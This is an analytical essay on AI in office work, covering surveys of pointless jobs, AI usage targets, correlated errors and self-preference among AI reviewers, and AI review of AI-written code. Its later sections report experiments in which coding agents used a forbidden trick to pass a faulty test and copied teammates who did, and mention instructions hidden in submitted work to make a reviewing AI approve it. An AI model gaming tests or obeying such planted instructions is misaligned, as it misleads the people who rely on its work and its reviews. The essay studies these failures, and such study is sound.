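He describes a friend whose employer required a diversity statement. The friend spent hours writing a thoughtful one, then had ChatGPT write another for comparison. The friend submitted the first one but suspected that the employer would have preferred ChatGPT's bland one. Those hours had probably gone into something the employer didn't want, and a machine could have saved them at no loss to anybody.

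Other ceremonies produce knowledge as a by-product. A manager who has to write an annual review must think for an hour about how one employee is doing, and may realise that she is bored or underpaid. The review may then go unread, and anyone who judged the process by the document would call it useless. If AI writes the review, the company still has the document but loses the hour of thought. Fourcade and Farrell add that an employee will accept a bad review more readily if she believes the manager put effort into it.

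This is a worse outcome than the one in the entrenchment argument, because automation here turns a process that did some good into one that does none, while the paperwork looks the same. It could also lead companies to abolish reviews, which may be hard to defend once everyone knows that software writes them. Fourcade and Farrell expect trust in such documents to decline, but they do not measure how fast, or whether organisations then drop the ceremony or keep performing it.

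### How much pointless work there is

The entrenchment argument matters more if a lot of work is pointless, and David Graeber thought a great deal of it was. In his 2018 book on pointless jobs, he relied mainly on two polls. In one, by YouGov in 2015, 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. In the other, 40 per cent of Dutch workers did not find their job meaningful. After adding the pointless tasks inside useful jobs, he concluded that at least half of all work could disappear without any real difference.

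Soffia, Wood and Burchell tested his claims in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022), using a survey of nearly 30,000 employees in the European Union. Dur and Van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs* used a survey of 27,000 workers in 37 countries. The sociologist Simon Walo analysed answers from 1,811 American workers, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. These surveys and the British poll all date from 2015, but their results vary widely.

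| Survey | What the workers said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | My job makes no meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| Walo, United States | I rarely or never feel that my work is useful and benefits society | 19% |
| Dur and Van Lent, 37 countries | I disagree that my job is useful to society | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues, European Union | I rarely or never feel that I am doing useful work | 4.8% |

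The British share is 10 per cent in Dur and Van Lent's data and 37 per cent in YouGov's for the same year. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. A plumber may think that he does nothing for "the world" while knowing that he helps the people whose leaks he fixes. Soffia and colleagues' question is closest to Graeber's definition, under which a job is pointless only if it meets no demand and improves nobody's life.

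The surveys also don't show pointless jobs where Graeber expected them, at least in Europe. In Soffia and colleagues' data, 1.3 per cent of lawyers and similar professionals felt their work was useless, compared with 9.7 per cent of refuse collectors and similar workers, and 15.2 per cent of labourers. The share of all employees who felt this way fell from about 7 per cent in 2005 to 4.8 per cent in 2015, whereas Graeber believed it was rising quickly. Soffia and colleagues suspect that people call their work useless when managers treat them badly or give them no chance to use their skills.

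Walo's results support Graeber more. He compared Americans with equally routine jobs, equal freedom and equally good managers. Those in finance and sales were still more than twice as likely as others to call their work socially useless, and managers and office assistants were slightly less than twice as likely. Dur and Van Lent also found that a high share of workers in sales, marketing and finance saw their jobs as useless, but managers in their data were no more likely than other workers to do so.

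These surveys cover whole jobs, so a nurse who fills in forms that nobody reads will still say, correctly, that her job is useful. They also rely on workers knowing whether their work is useful, and the clerks in Hammer's regional offices would have called their reports useful too. So the evidence goes against Graeber's estimate that about half of all work is pointless, but it doesn't show how many pointless tasks useful jobs contain. Those jobs are where AI is most likely to preserve pointless tasks.

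Graeber, like Parkinson, argued that pointless jobs exist because powerful people gain status from having staff. If he was right about some of these jobs, a manager who uses AI to write a report loses the staff who made it worth having, and may stop caring whether it continues. Alternatively, the report may outlast the job, because a program now produces it every month and cancelling it would take effort.

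### What automation can bring to light

The strongest reply to the entrenchment argument is that people who spend 660 fewer hours a year on a useless report can do something else with that time.

Automation can also reveal that a process is useless. Before programmers could computerise an old procedure, somebody had to write down who sent which form to whom and what happened to it next. An analyst who finds that the form is simply filed away at the end may ask why the procedure exists. Ford's managers studied their payment system in detail before changing it, though their ambition came from the comparison with Mazda.

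A chatbot doesn't require anyone to describe the process first. An employee can paste in last month's report with this month's figures and get a new one without knowing who reads it. The most common way of using generative AI at work therefore skips the step that used to expose useless work. A company that wants AI agents to run a whole process has more reason to describe it first, because the agents need instructions for unusual cases.

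AI could also make it easier to abolish pointless processes. Much of the 200 hours in the example goes on finding out who uses the report, and software can search the records of who has opened it. If abolishing the report took 50 hours instead of 200, the time saved would make up for those hours in a little over three months even with AI writing the report, almost as quickly as when people wrote it by hand.

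Another reply is that redesign takes time. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that companies adopting a major new technology also have to spend heavily on training, new procedures and reorganisation. Official statistics count the hours this takes as a cost but mostly don't count the new procedures as something of value the company has produced, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, when companies benefit from procedures they have already paid for, it is too high. On a graph the error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J. For computers and software, the paper estimates that counting this hidden investment would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 per cent above the official figure.

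On this view, it is unsurprising that companies have so far used AI mainly to do old tasks faster. In 1990, decades after large companies began buying computers, Hammer was complaining about their disappointing results, and redesigns like Ford's were just beginning to spread.

But the J-curve describes what happens when companies invest in redesign, and it doesn't guarantee that they will. A company that uses AI to write its old reports and stops there has made no such investment, so it has no later gain to wait for. The theory is also hard to disprove in the early years, because any disappointing result could be the bottom of the J. Spending would be a better guide than productivity, because the later gain is plausible only if companies are paying people to rethink their procedures and not just buying licences.

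American insurers dropped some of their prior-authorization requirements in 2025, while AI was spreading. This shows that automation doesn't always stop people from abolishing paperwork. It isn't a sign that AI exposed the requirements as useless, because the insurers had agreed to simplify the rules.

### Targets for using AI

There is little direct evidence that AI keeps useless processes alive. A good test would be to take a few hundred procedures that an organisation suspects are pointless, automate half of them at random and count how many in each half still exist three years later. None of the studies described so far did anything like this. In the British government's Copilot trials, staff answered questions about time and satisfaction, and their answers can't show whether anyone needed the documents. The unchanged meetings in Microsoft's experiment are consistent with the entrenchment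 argument, but also with several other explanations.

There is better evidence that managers can create new busy work by telling people to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant, but monthly totals clustered at the target, and 31 per cent of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. The company later cut the target to 100 at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches that had changed with those that hadn't.

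The number of queries fell by 30 per cent, and padding (repeats and off-task queries) made up about 90 per cent of the drop. Out of every 100 queries under the old, higher target, roughly 31 were padding. After the change about 70 were left, of which perhaps four were padding. The number of useful queries hardly fell, so the higher target had added almost nothing except padding.

Gong and colleagues also found that sales employees sold 7 per cent more a month after the change. Saved time alone can't easily explain this. Seven per cent of a 160-hour month is about 11 hours, and an employee who used to send 200 queries would now send about 60 fewer. Each of those queries would have had to take 11 minutes to account for the increase, but pasting in an old question takes a few seconds. The target may have distracted or annoyed sales staff, or the company may have changed something else for them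 at the same time.

Several technology companies have had similar trouble with tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. Employees call running up a high count "tokenmaxxing". Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week and began ranking staff by tokens in 2026, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some staff responded by setting AI agents to work on tasks that nobody needed. Amazon had told staff that the count would not affect their performance reviews, but *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees believed managers were watching it anyway.

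A Meta employee built a similar ranking of about 85,000 colleagues, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million each, far more text than anyone could read, though much of it was probably software repeatedly processing the same files. It is impossible to tell from the total how much of this work was useful. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies were deliberately wasting tokens to meet targets.

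Targets are a sensible way to get people started. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thinks most people won't change how they work without a reason to, and the rise in first-time use at the medical-device company supports him. A low target for a few months might be enough, without causing much padding. Gong and colleagues' results don't show how low the target could be, because the company stopped at 100.

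Amazon has since shut its ranking down. SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, says that AI costs had risen without a matching gain for the business. In October 2026, Amazon urged its engineers to judge AI by what it does for customers and the business, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring*. The shutdown fits the first part of the entrenchment argument, since a useless activity ended within months once it became expensive, although embarrassing press coverage may have sped up the decision.

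The expense was for computing, though. An agent that sorts the same emails all night takes up hardly any of its owner's working day, so no employee had a reason to complain. Amazon noticed because it could see the cost of the tokens. A company that pays a flat monthly fee for its AI tools would not see that cost, and its agents could go on doing pointless work for years.

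## When one AI judges another's work

A company that has AI write its reports soon has too few people to read them, and the obvious remedy is to have a second AI read them first. In closed-loop review, AI both produces and reviews the work, whether or not a person looks at it afterwards.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes a bold case for having AI review AI's work. He argues that a colleague can read the few hundred careful lines of code a developer writes in a day, but a language model writes that many in seconds. In his view, people who have to approve everything it writes fall behind, cut corners and approve whatever looks right. In a shorter essay, he gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" and extends it from software to science, law and medicine.

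Human reviewers also miss a lot. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which found that code reviews rarely caught deep faults, and two-thirds of employees who use AI at work admit to relying on its output without evaluating it. Compared with that record, an AI reviewer doesn't have to be very good to be useful. But this comparison leaves out the option of producing less. If writers have to read every report before sending it, the company sends only as many reports as they have read.

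### What a second AI adds

Suppose AI writes 1,000 reports and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewing AI misses 20 per cent of errors, and it is no more likely to miss the kinds of error the writing AI tends to make than any other kind. Then 20 wrong reports get through, or 2 per cent of the total.

If the writing model and the reviewing model learned the same wrong date from the same web pages, the reviewer will pass a report that contains it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and shared blind spots like this make the reviewer miss 80 per cent of them. Then 80 wrong reports get through, or 8 per cent of the total.

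| Wrong reports that get through, out of 1,000 | Reviewer with separate blind spots | Reviewer with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 100 |
| One AI reviewer | 20 | 80 |
| The same reviewer, run twice | 19 | 76 |
| One AI reviewer, then an unrelated one | 4 | 16 |

The table is based on two assumptions. A second run of the same reviewer catches 5 per cent of the errors it missed the first time, and an unrelated reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors that reach it. Running the same reviewer again costs little, but under these assumptions it catches few additional errors.

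The company can't easily tell whether its reviewer shares the writing AI's blind spots. A reviewer with separate blind spots rejects 80 reports, and one with shared blind spots rejects only 20. A manager who sees only the rejections would conclude that the writing AI is four times as reliable in the second case, when it is equally reliable in both. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports that *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini and others, calls using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". Catalini worries that it creates false confidence when both systems share the same assumptions.

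That confidence can leave a company worse off than it was without the reviewer. Say a manager used to skim every report and catch half of the 100 wrong ones, so 50 got through. The company then adds a reviewer with shared blind spots, which catches only 20 of the 100. If the manager keeps skimming, 40 wrong reports get through, but if she stops because she trusts the reviewer's approval, 80 get through.

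Real reviewers also reject good work, which the table leaves out. Somebody has to look into each rejection, as cURL's maintainers did with the false alarms from an AI scan of their code.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Whether a real reviewer lets through nearer 2 per cent or 8 per cent depends on how often models fail on the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, most of them with ten possible answers, 349 models matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models,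 even when they came from different companies.

These rates don't translate directly into missed errors, because a reviewer that is wrong in a different way from the writer will still object. But Kim and colleagues also used strong models to mark other models' answers. The markers gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They gave better models too little credit because they rejected right answers to questions they got wrong themselves. A company that upgrades its AI writer but keeps last year's AI as the reviewer should therefore expect the reviewer to reject more good work.

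*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend among 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the fact that accurate models agree more often anyway. The study also had nine models grade written answers from 39 others. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a bigger model from another family, Llama, right 67 per cent of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. The two formats aren't strictly comparable, but the grader seems to have overrated both models and ranked them in the wrong order.

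Some of these shared mistakes come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines MMLU-Pro, the test Goel and colleagues used for their grading experiment, and finds 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, sometimes because the question or its answer key was flawed. A faulty answer key makes models look more alike than they are, but seven questions out of more than 12,000 can't explain much of the pattern.

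Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a bad change, and his remedy is to require several independent AI reviewers to agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such a panel is. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also answered. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of *n* members is worth:

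**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Here ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9 per cent of those answers were wrong. With independent judges, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

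An answer counts as wrong in this experiment if it differs from the one most of the 100 people gave. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a set of paired replies with definite right answers. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six votes, based on drawing ten answers at random from the hundred for each item, as if the people were interchangeable.

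A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, connects this correlation to the table. They use it for two models that judge the same claims, but it also fits a writer and a reviewer. Let *p* be the chance that the writing AI gets a report wrong and *q* the chance that the reviewing AI has the same blind spot on a typical report. The share of all reports that are wrong and get through is

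**p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))**

With *p* at 10 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, this comes to 2 per cent plus 12 per cent times ρ. The 8 per cent in the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. On the two tasks in which Kohli's models chose between two answers, the average correlations were 0.33 and 0.44, which would give about 6 and 7 per cent. The conversion is rough because none of those models was reviewing another's work, but it puts an ordinary pair of 2025 models much nearer to 8 per cent than to 2.

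Choosing a reviewer model from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 models from five families and found that errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent under one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent under another. The formula explains why. At a correlation of 0.4, the reviewer in the example lets through 6.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 cuts that to 5.6 per cent, while halving the reviewer's own error rate cuts it to 4.6 per cent. A buyer should therefore give a reviewer's accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different supplier.

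Adding models to a panel also doesn't help with problems that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of them, about 5 per cent, so no vote among the 67 could have produced the right answer. The correlations between pairs of models predicted fewer than half as many such problems, so pairwise figures make large panels look safer than they are. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. This limit applies to picking a right answer, which is harder than noticing a wrong one. If 67 models give 30 different answers, a person can see that the problem needs checking.

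### Judges that favour their own writing

A model can misjudge work even when it has all the facts right. For example, it may show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own text above text of equal quality from elsewhere. Researchers had noticed this by 2023, and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether it happens because models recognise their own writing.

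Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. All three chose their own disproportionately often. When asked which texts it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained the two weaker models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two texts, showed the same relationship. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

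Newer models don't all have the bias, and some have the opposite one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of roughly equal quality. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three did neither. LongCat, from the Chinese company Meituan, consistently chose its own answer in 74 per cent of pairs, compared with 43 per cent for comparable answers it hadn't written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for comparable answers. Having the judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy, depth or clarity, reduced the bias by about a third on average.

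Two more AI models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed which answers were equally good. If both favour a certain style, a judge that doesn't will look biased when it isn't. Human experts agreed with their assessments in about 80 per cent of deliberately difficult cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this problem.

Using a sister model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues found in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) that judges from four families of freely available models favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this preference was associated with familiarity, as judges tended to favour text that was easy for them to predict. When the researchers swapped the order of two texts, the same judges changed their verdict 55 per cent of the time. These were 2024 models, and stronger ones are probably more consistent, but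 anyone using AI to compare two pieces of work should run each comparison in both orders.

### Screening job applicants

Cover letters lost much of their value as a signal once AI could write them. If an employer's screening AI also prefers the output of certain tools, the shortlist depends partly on which tool an applicant used.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models produce their own versions. Each model then chose between its version and the human one. The major models favoured their own by 67 to 82 per cent, after the researchers had controlled for content quality. These figures appear to be margins rather than shares of choices won, because Xu and colleagues also describe DeepSeek-V3 as favouring its own résumés over GPT-4o's by 28 per cent. If that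 were a share, DeepSeek-V3 would have chosen GPT-4o's résumés more often than its own.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Results were mixed when models compared their own résumés with those of other models, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference. Most of the disadvantage therefore falls on people who don't use AI, and it would shrink if everybody did. Simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias against human résumés by 17 to 63 per cent.

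Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. They matched each of ten real job advertisements with fifty real CVs. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of those models also scored the candidates out of ten, based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. This produced 414,000 evaluations.

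When the judges saw only the letter, they gave the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.45 points more than the average writer. Once they could also see the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. Two small models that run free on an applicant's own laptop ranked last in both cases.

Even 0.12 points can matter near a cut-off. In a test where the judge saw the CV as well as the letter, Pagan and colleagues gave the stronger 25 candidates for each job letters from one model and the weaker 25 letters from another. They counted how many of the weaker group overtook someone in the stronger one. In the worst pairing, the strong candidates used one of the laptop models, Llama-3.1-8B, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the mismatch. Roughly two more lost theirs because adding a letter reshuffled close scores, which happened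 even when everyone used the same model.

The choice of tool roughly doubled the number of strong candidates who missed out, but only in a setup designed as a worst case. In a real pool, strong and weak candidates use a mixture of tools, and many of the differences would cancel out. "Strong" here also means that the judge ranked the candidate highly on the CV alone, and nobody knows who would have done the job better.

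Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. Even with 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent under random selection. But all 20 employers had the same job description, so 20 perfect judges would have picked the same quarter and left out 75 per cent. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many of the excluded applicants deserved an interview.

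Pagan and colleagues traced nearly all of the judges' preferences to features anyone can measure, especially how closely a letter matches the wording of the advertisement and how easy it is to read. That makes the bias easier to correct, but applicants and the companies that sell them writing tools can also imitate those features.

### When the writer learns what passes

The figures so far are for work that is reviewed once. In practice, a rejected report usually goes back to the writing AI for another attempt. Suppose the writing AI can't get a particular report right, and the reviewer misses a bad version 20 per cent of the time. If the chance of a miss is independent on each attempt, a bad version passes within five attempts 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and within ten attempts 89 per cent of the time.

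A writing AI that receives the reviewer's objections can pass review more often than chance would predict, because it can remove whatever drew the objection, which is sometimes the error itself and sometimes only the awkward sentence that revealed it. Some people will also try to cheat. Monperrus warns that someone could hide an instruction in the submitted work telling the reviewing AI to approve it, and he concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this.

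The clearest experiments on how AI agents adapt to what gets accepted are in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which ran 17 of them with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The only way to pass was a trick that the instructions forbade. Working alone, agents built on one OpenAI model used the trick 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions and whether each had been accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted trick in the record, 94 per cent used one themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

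The faulty test that accepted the tricks was an automatic check with no judgement. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code, and it worked very well as a filter, approving only 1 of 172 tricks. But it was a poor deterrent, since 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a trick in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still used one. Every further attempt would still need reviewing, though with an AI reviewer this would mostly cost money rather than take up people's time.

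Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never used the trick, and in all 84 cases where it could see that the trick had been accepted, it reported the faulty test instead. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, and 2 did after a second warning. All the tasks were programming problems with a single bad test, and Vaid planted the first trick in most experiments, so it isn't clear how often such cheating would start on its own in a company. People seem to adapt to a bad measure in much the same way, like the employees who padded their AI queries to reach a monthly target.

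### Checks that don't rest on a model's opinion

AI review works best when the verdict comes from something other than a model's reading of the text, such as a software test. A test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one, so it doesn't matter whether the two models learned from the same web pages. Monperrus's case is strongest here, because an AI reviewer can run every test, look up the history of each piece of code and try out a repair, while a person often just reads the changed lines. Vaid's experiments show the limit of relying on tests, since the trick worked only because a test was wrong. If the AI that writes the code also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

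Mathematics has a stricter check. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small fixed program verifies every step and rejects any proof with a gap. An AI can make a thousand bad attempts and none will pass, whereas a reviewer that misses 20 per cent of errors would soon let one through. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but reading a statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof.

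Most office documents can't be tested or proved as a whole, though parts of them can. Software can compare a report's totals with the accounts and look up whether each paper it cites exists. The second check would have caught the invented references in Deloitte Australia's report. Other parts, such as sales forecasts, can be checked only once the outcome is known. In hiring, outcomes arrive late and only for the people who got the job, so an employer never finds out how well the applicants its AI screened out would have done.

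Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that works without knowing the right answer. For example, the researchers ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If it agrees with both, it is wrong about one. The check exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the cases in which two models both agreed with a false claim, depending on the test set, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't expose a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because that looks the same as a confident right answer.

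A company can also measure its AI reviewer by having a person check a random sample of the reports the reviewer approves. In the example of 1,000 reports, about 2 in 100 approved reports are wrong if the two models have separate blind spots, and about 8 in 100 if they share them, so a sample of 100 will usually show which is the case. If a careful check takes half an hour per report, the sample takes 50 hours, and the company should repeat it whenever either model changes.

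How to use the answer depends on how much damage a wrong report causes. The next table shows the total time everyone spends on the 1,000 reports, assuming that redoing a rejected report takes an hour, that a person who checks every report catches every error, and that AI reviewers never reject good work.

| Total hours | A wrong report wastes 4 hours | A wrong report wastes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
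| No review | 400 | 4,000 |
| AI reviewer with shared blind spots | 340 | 3,220 |
| AI reviewer with separate blind spots | 160 | 880 |
| A person checks every report | 600 | 600 |

For routine reports, having a person check everything takes more time than the errors do, and even a poor AI reviewer is slightly better than none. Where a mistake wastes a week, as it might in a contract, human checking is worth the 600 hours whichever AI reviewer the company could have used instead. Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes and for work where the law requires a named person to be accountable. The hard part is deciding in advance which reports need a person, and if a company leaves that decision to the same AI, the AI's blind spots can affect that decision too.

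## AI reviewing AI-written code

AI agents write whole changes to programs and other AI tools comment on them, so software teams already have to decide which AI-written work needs a person's attention. Many open-source projects work in public on GitHub, a website that records who proposed each change, who commented on it and whether the project accepted it. Few other kinds of work leave such a full record.

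### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice for delivery if they change their address. A developer describes the bug to a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent finds the faulty code, edits a copy, runs the project's tests and opens a pull request that explains the fix. An AI reviewer such as CodeRabbit reads the changed lines and comments that the fix fails for customers who pick up their orders. The agent corrects the fix, and the reviewer may read the change again.

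Somebody then has to decide whether to merge the change into the program. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined 281 agent-written pull requests that only bots had reviewed, and found that the bots had commented on every one without formally approving or rejecting any. The decision therefore usually falls to a person, who may read the code, read only the AI's comments, or read neither before merging. Some companies let software approve low-risk changes.

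AI reviewers comment quickly. In public GitHub records, half of all first AI reviews came within 1.2 minutes when the reviewer and the writer were different products, and within 4.7 minutes when they were the same one. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), Cloudflare's account of its own projects, reports that the typical wait for a first review there used to be hours.

### How often AI reviews AI

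Those timings come from *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), which identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. AI tools had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 per cent. The number reviewed grew from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third, though many of the agents only appeared that year.

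GitHub's Copilot both wrote and reviewed two-thirds of the 248,641 pull requests. Only 45,269, or 1.6 per cent of all agent-written pull requests, were reviewed by a different product from the one that wrote them. Even those may have been written and reviewed by the same model, because two products can run the same one. The figures therefore don't show how often the writer and reviewer shared blind spots.

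The 8.8 per cent is also uncertain. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted a pull request only if the agent left a recognisable signature, and they set aside another 1.7 million with weaker evidence. Their review data cover only AI reviewers, so a person may also have read any of these changes.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, did count people. They studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks).

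| Who left a review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those with a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
| Only AI | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| People and AI | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |

These shares follow from the paper's counts. Its text gives the mixed group as 40 per cent of reviewed pull requests, which would make the shares total 109 per cent.

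People visibly took part in about 16 per cent of cases, but this may undercount their involvement, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the humans'. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI, for example to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 per cent of those on human work.

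Human review may also have become more common since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to near 14 per cent in early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. They are wary of these numbers because in 40 per cent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she doesn't. Either choice is defensible, since she didn't write the code but does want the task finished.

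The practice seems widespread in companies. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47 per cent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). This figure covers private code and includes organisations that do this only sometimes, so it doesn't contradict the 8.8 per cent figure for public pull requests. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey.

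### Maintainers who got an AI reviewer

GitHub released an AI code reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) treats the release as a natural experiment. It compares how work changed over two years for 689 maintainers who started using the tool and 1,902 who didn't, all on projects written mainly in Python.

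Maintainers who had the AI reviewer handled about 10 per cent more pull requests, with about 14 per cent more comments on each, which makes roughly a quarter more comments in total. Some of these were presumably the AI reviewer's own, but somebody still had to read them. At cURL, too, the maintainers got busier even as the reports they received got better.

Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while submissions from bots kept rising. People's changes also became smaller, with 14 per cent fewer added lines and 34 per cent fewer files. Smaller changes are easier to review, so the maintainers' hours may have grown less than the number of pull requests did.

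People's pull requests merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them. At any given moment, an open one was about 4 per cent more likely to be accepted than a pull request Copilot had not reviewed. For bots' pull requests that Copilot reviewed, the chance was 21 per cent lower. But Xu and colleagues compared both groups with the same pool of unreviewed pull requests, which includes both people's and bots' work and is probably mostly people's. The bot result may therefore mean only that projects are slow to merge bots' pull requests, with or without an AI reviewer.

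Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to AI agents, and they sent 1.7 per cent of all pull requests. The other bots follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update whenever a component has a new version. AI also wrote an unknown amount of the code submitted from people's accounts. The study therefore tests the effects of AI review, but provides little evidence about AI reviewing AI-written code.

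Another problem is that maintainers chose when to switch the reviewer on, and a maintainer who saw a busy spring coming had more reason to do it. Xu and colleagues got similar results when they left out owners' work on their own projects, but this doesn't solve the timing problem, so 10 per cent may be too high.

Maintainers also need more than faster comments. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and distinguished whether a change is correct from whether it can reasonably be reviewed. A correct change is still hard to review if nobody explains why the project needs it. Most respondents didn't object to AI-written code as such, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. The reviewer has to supply whatever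 is missing.

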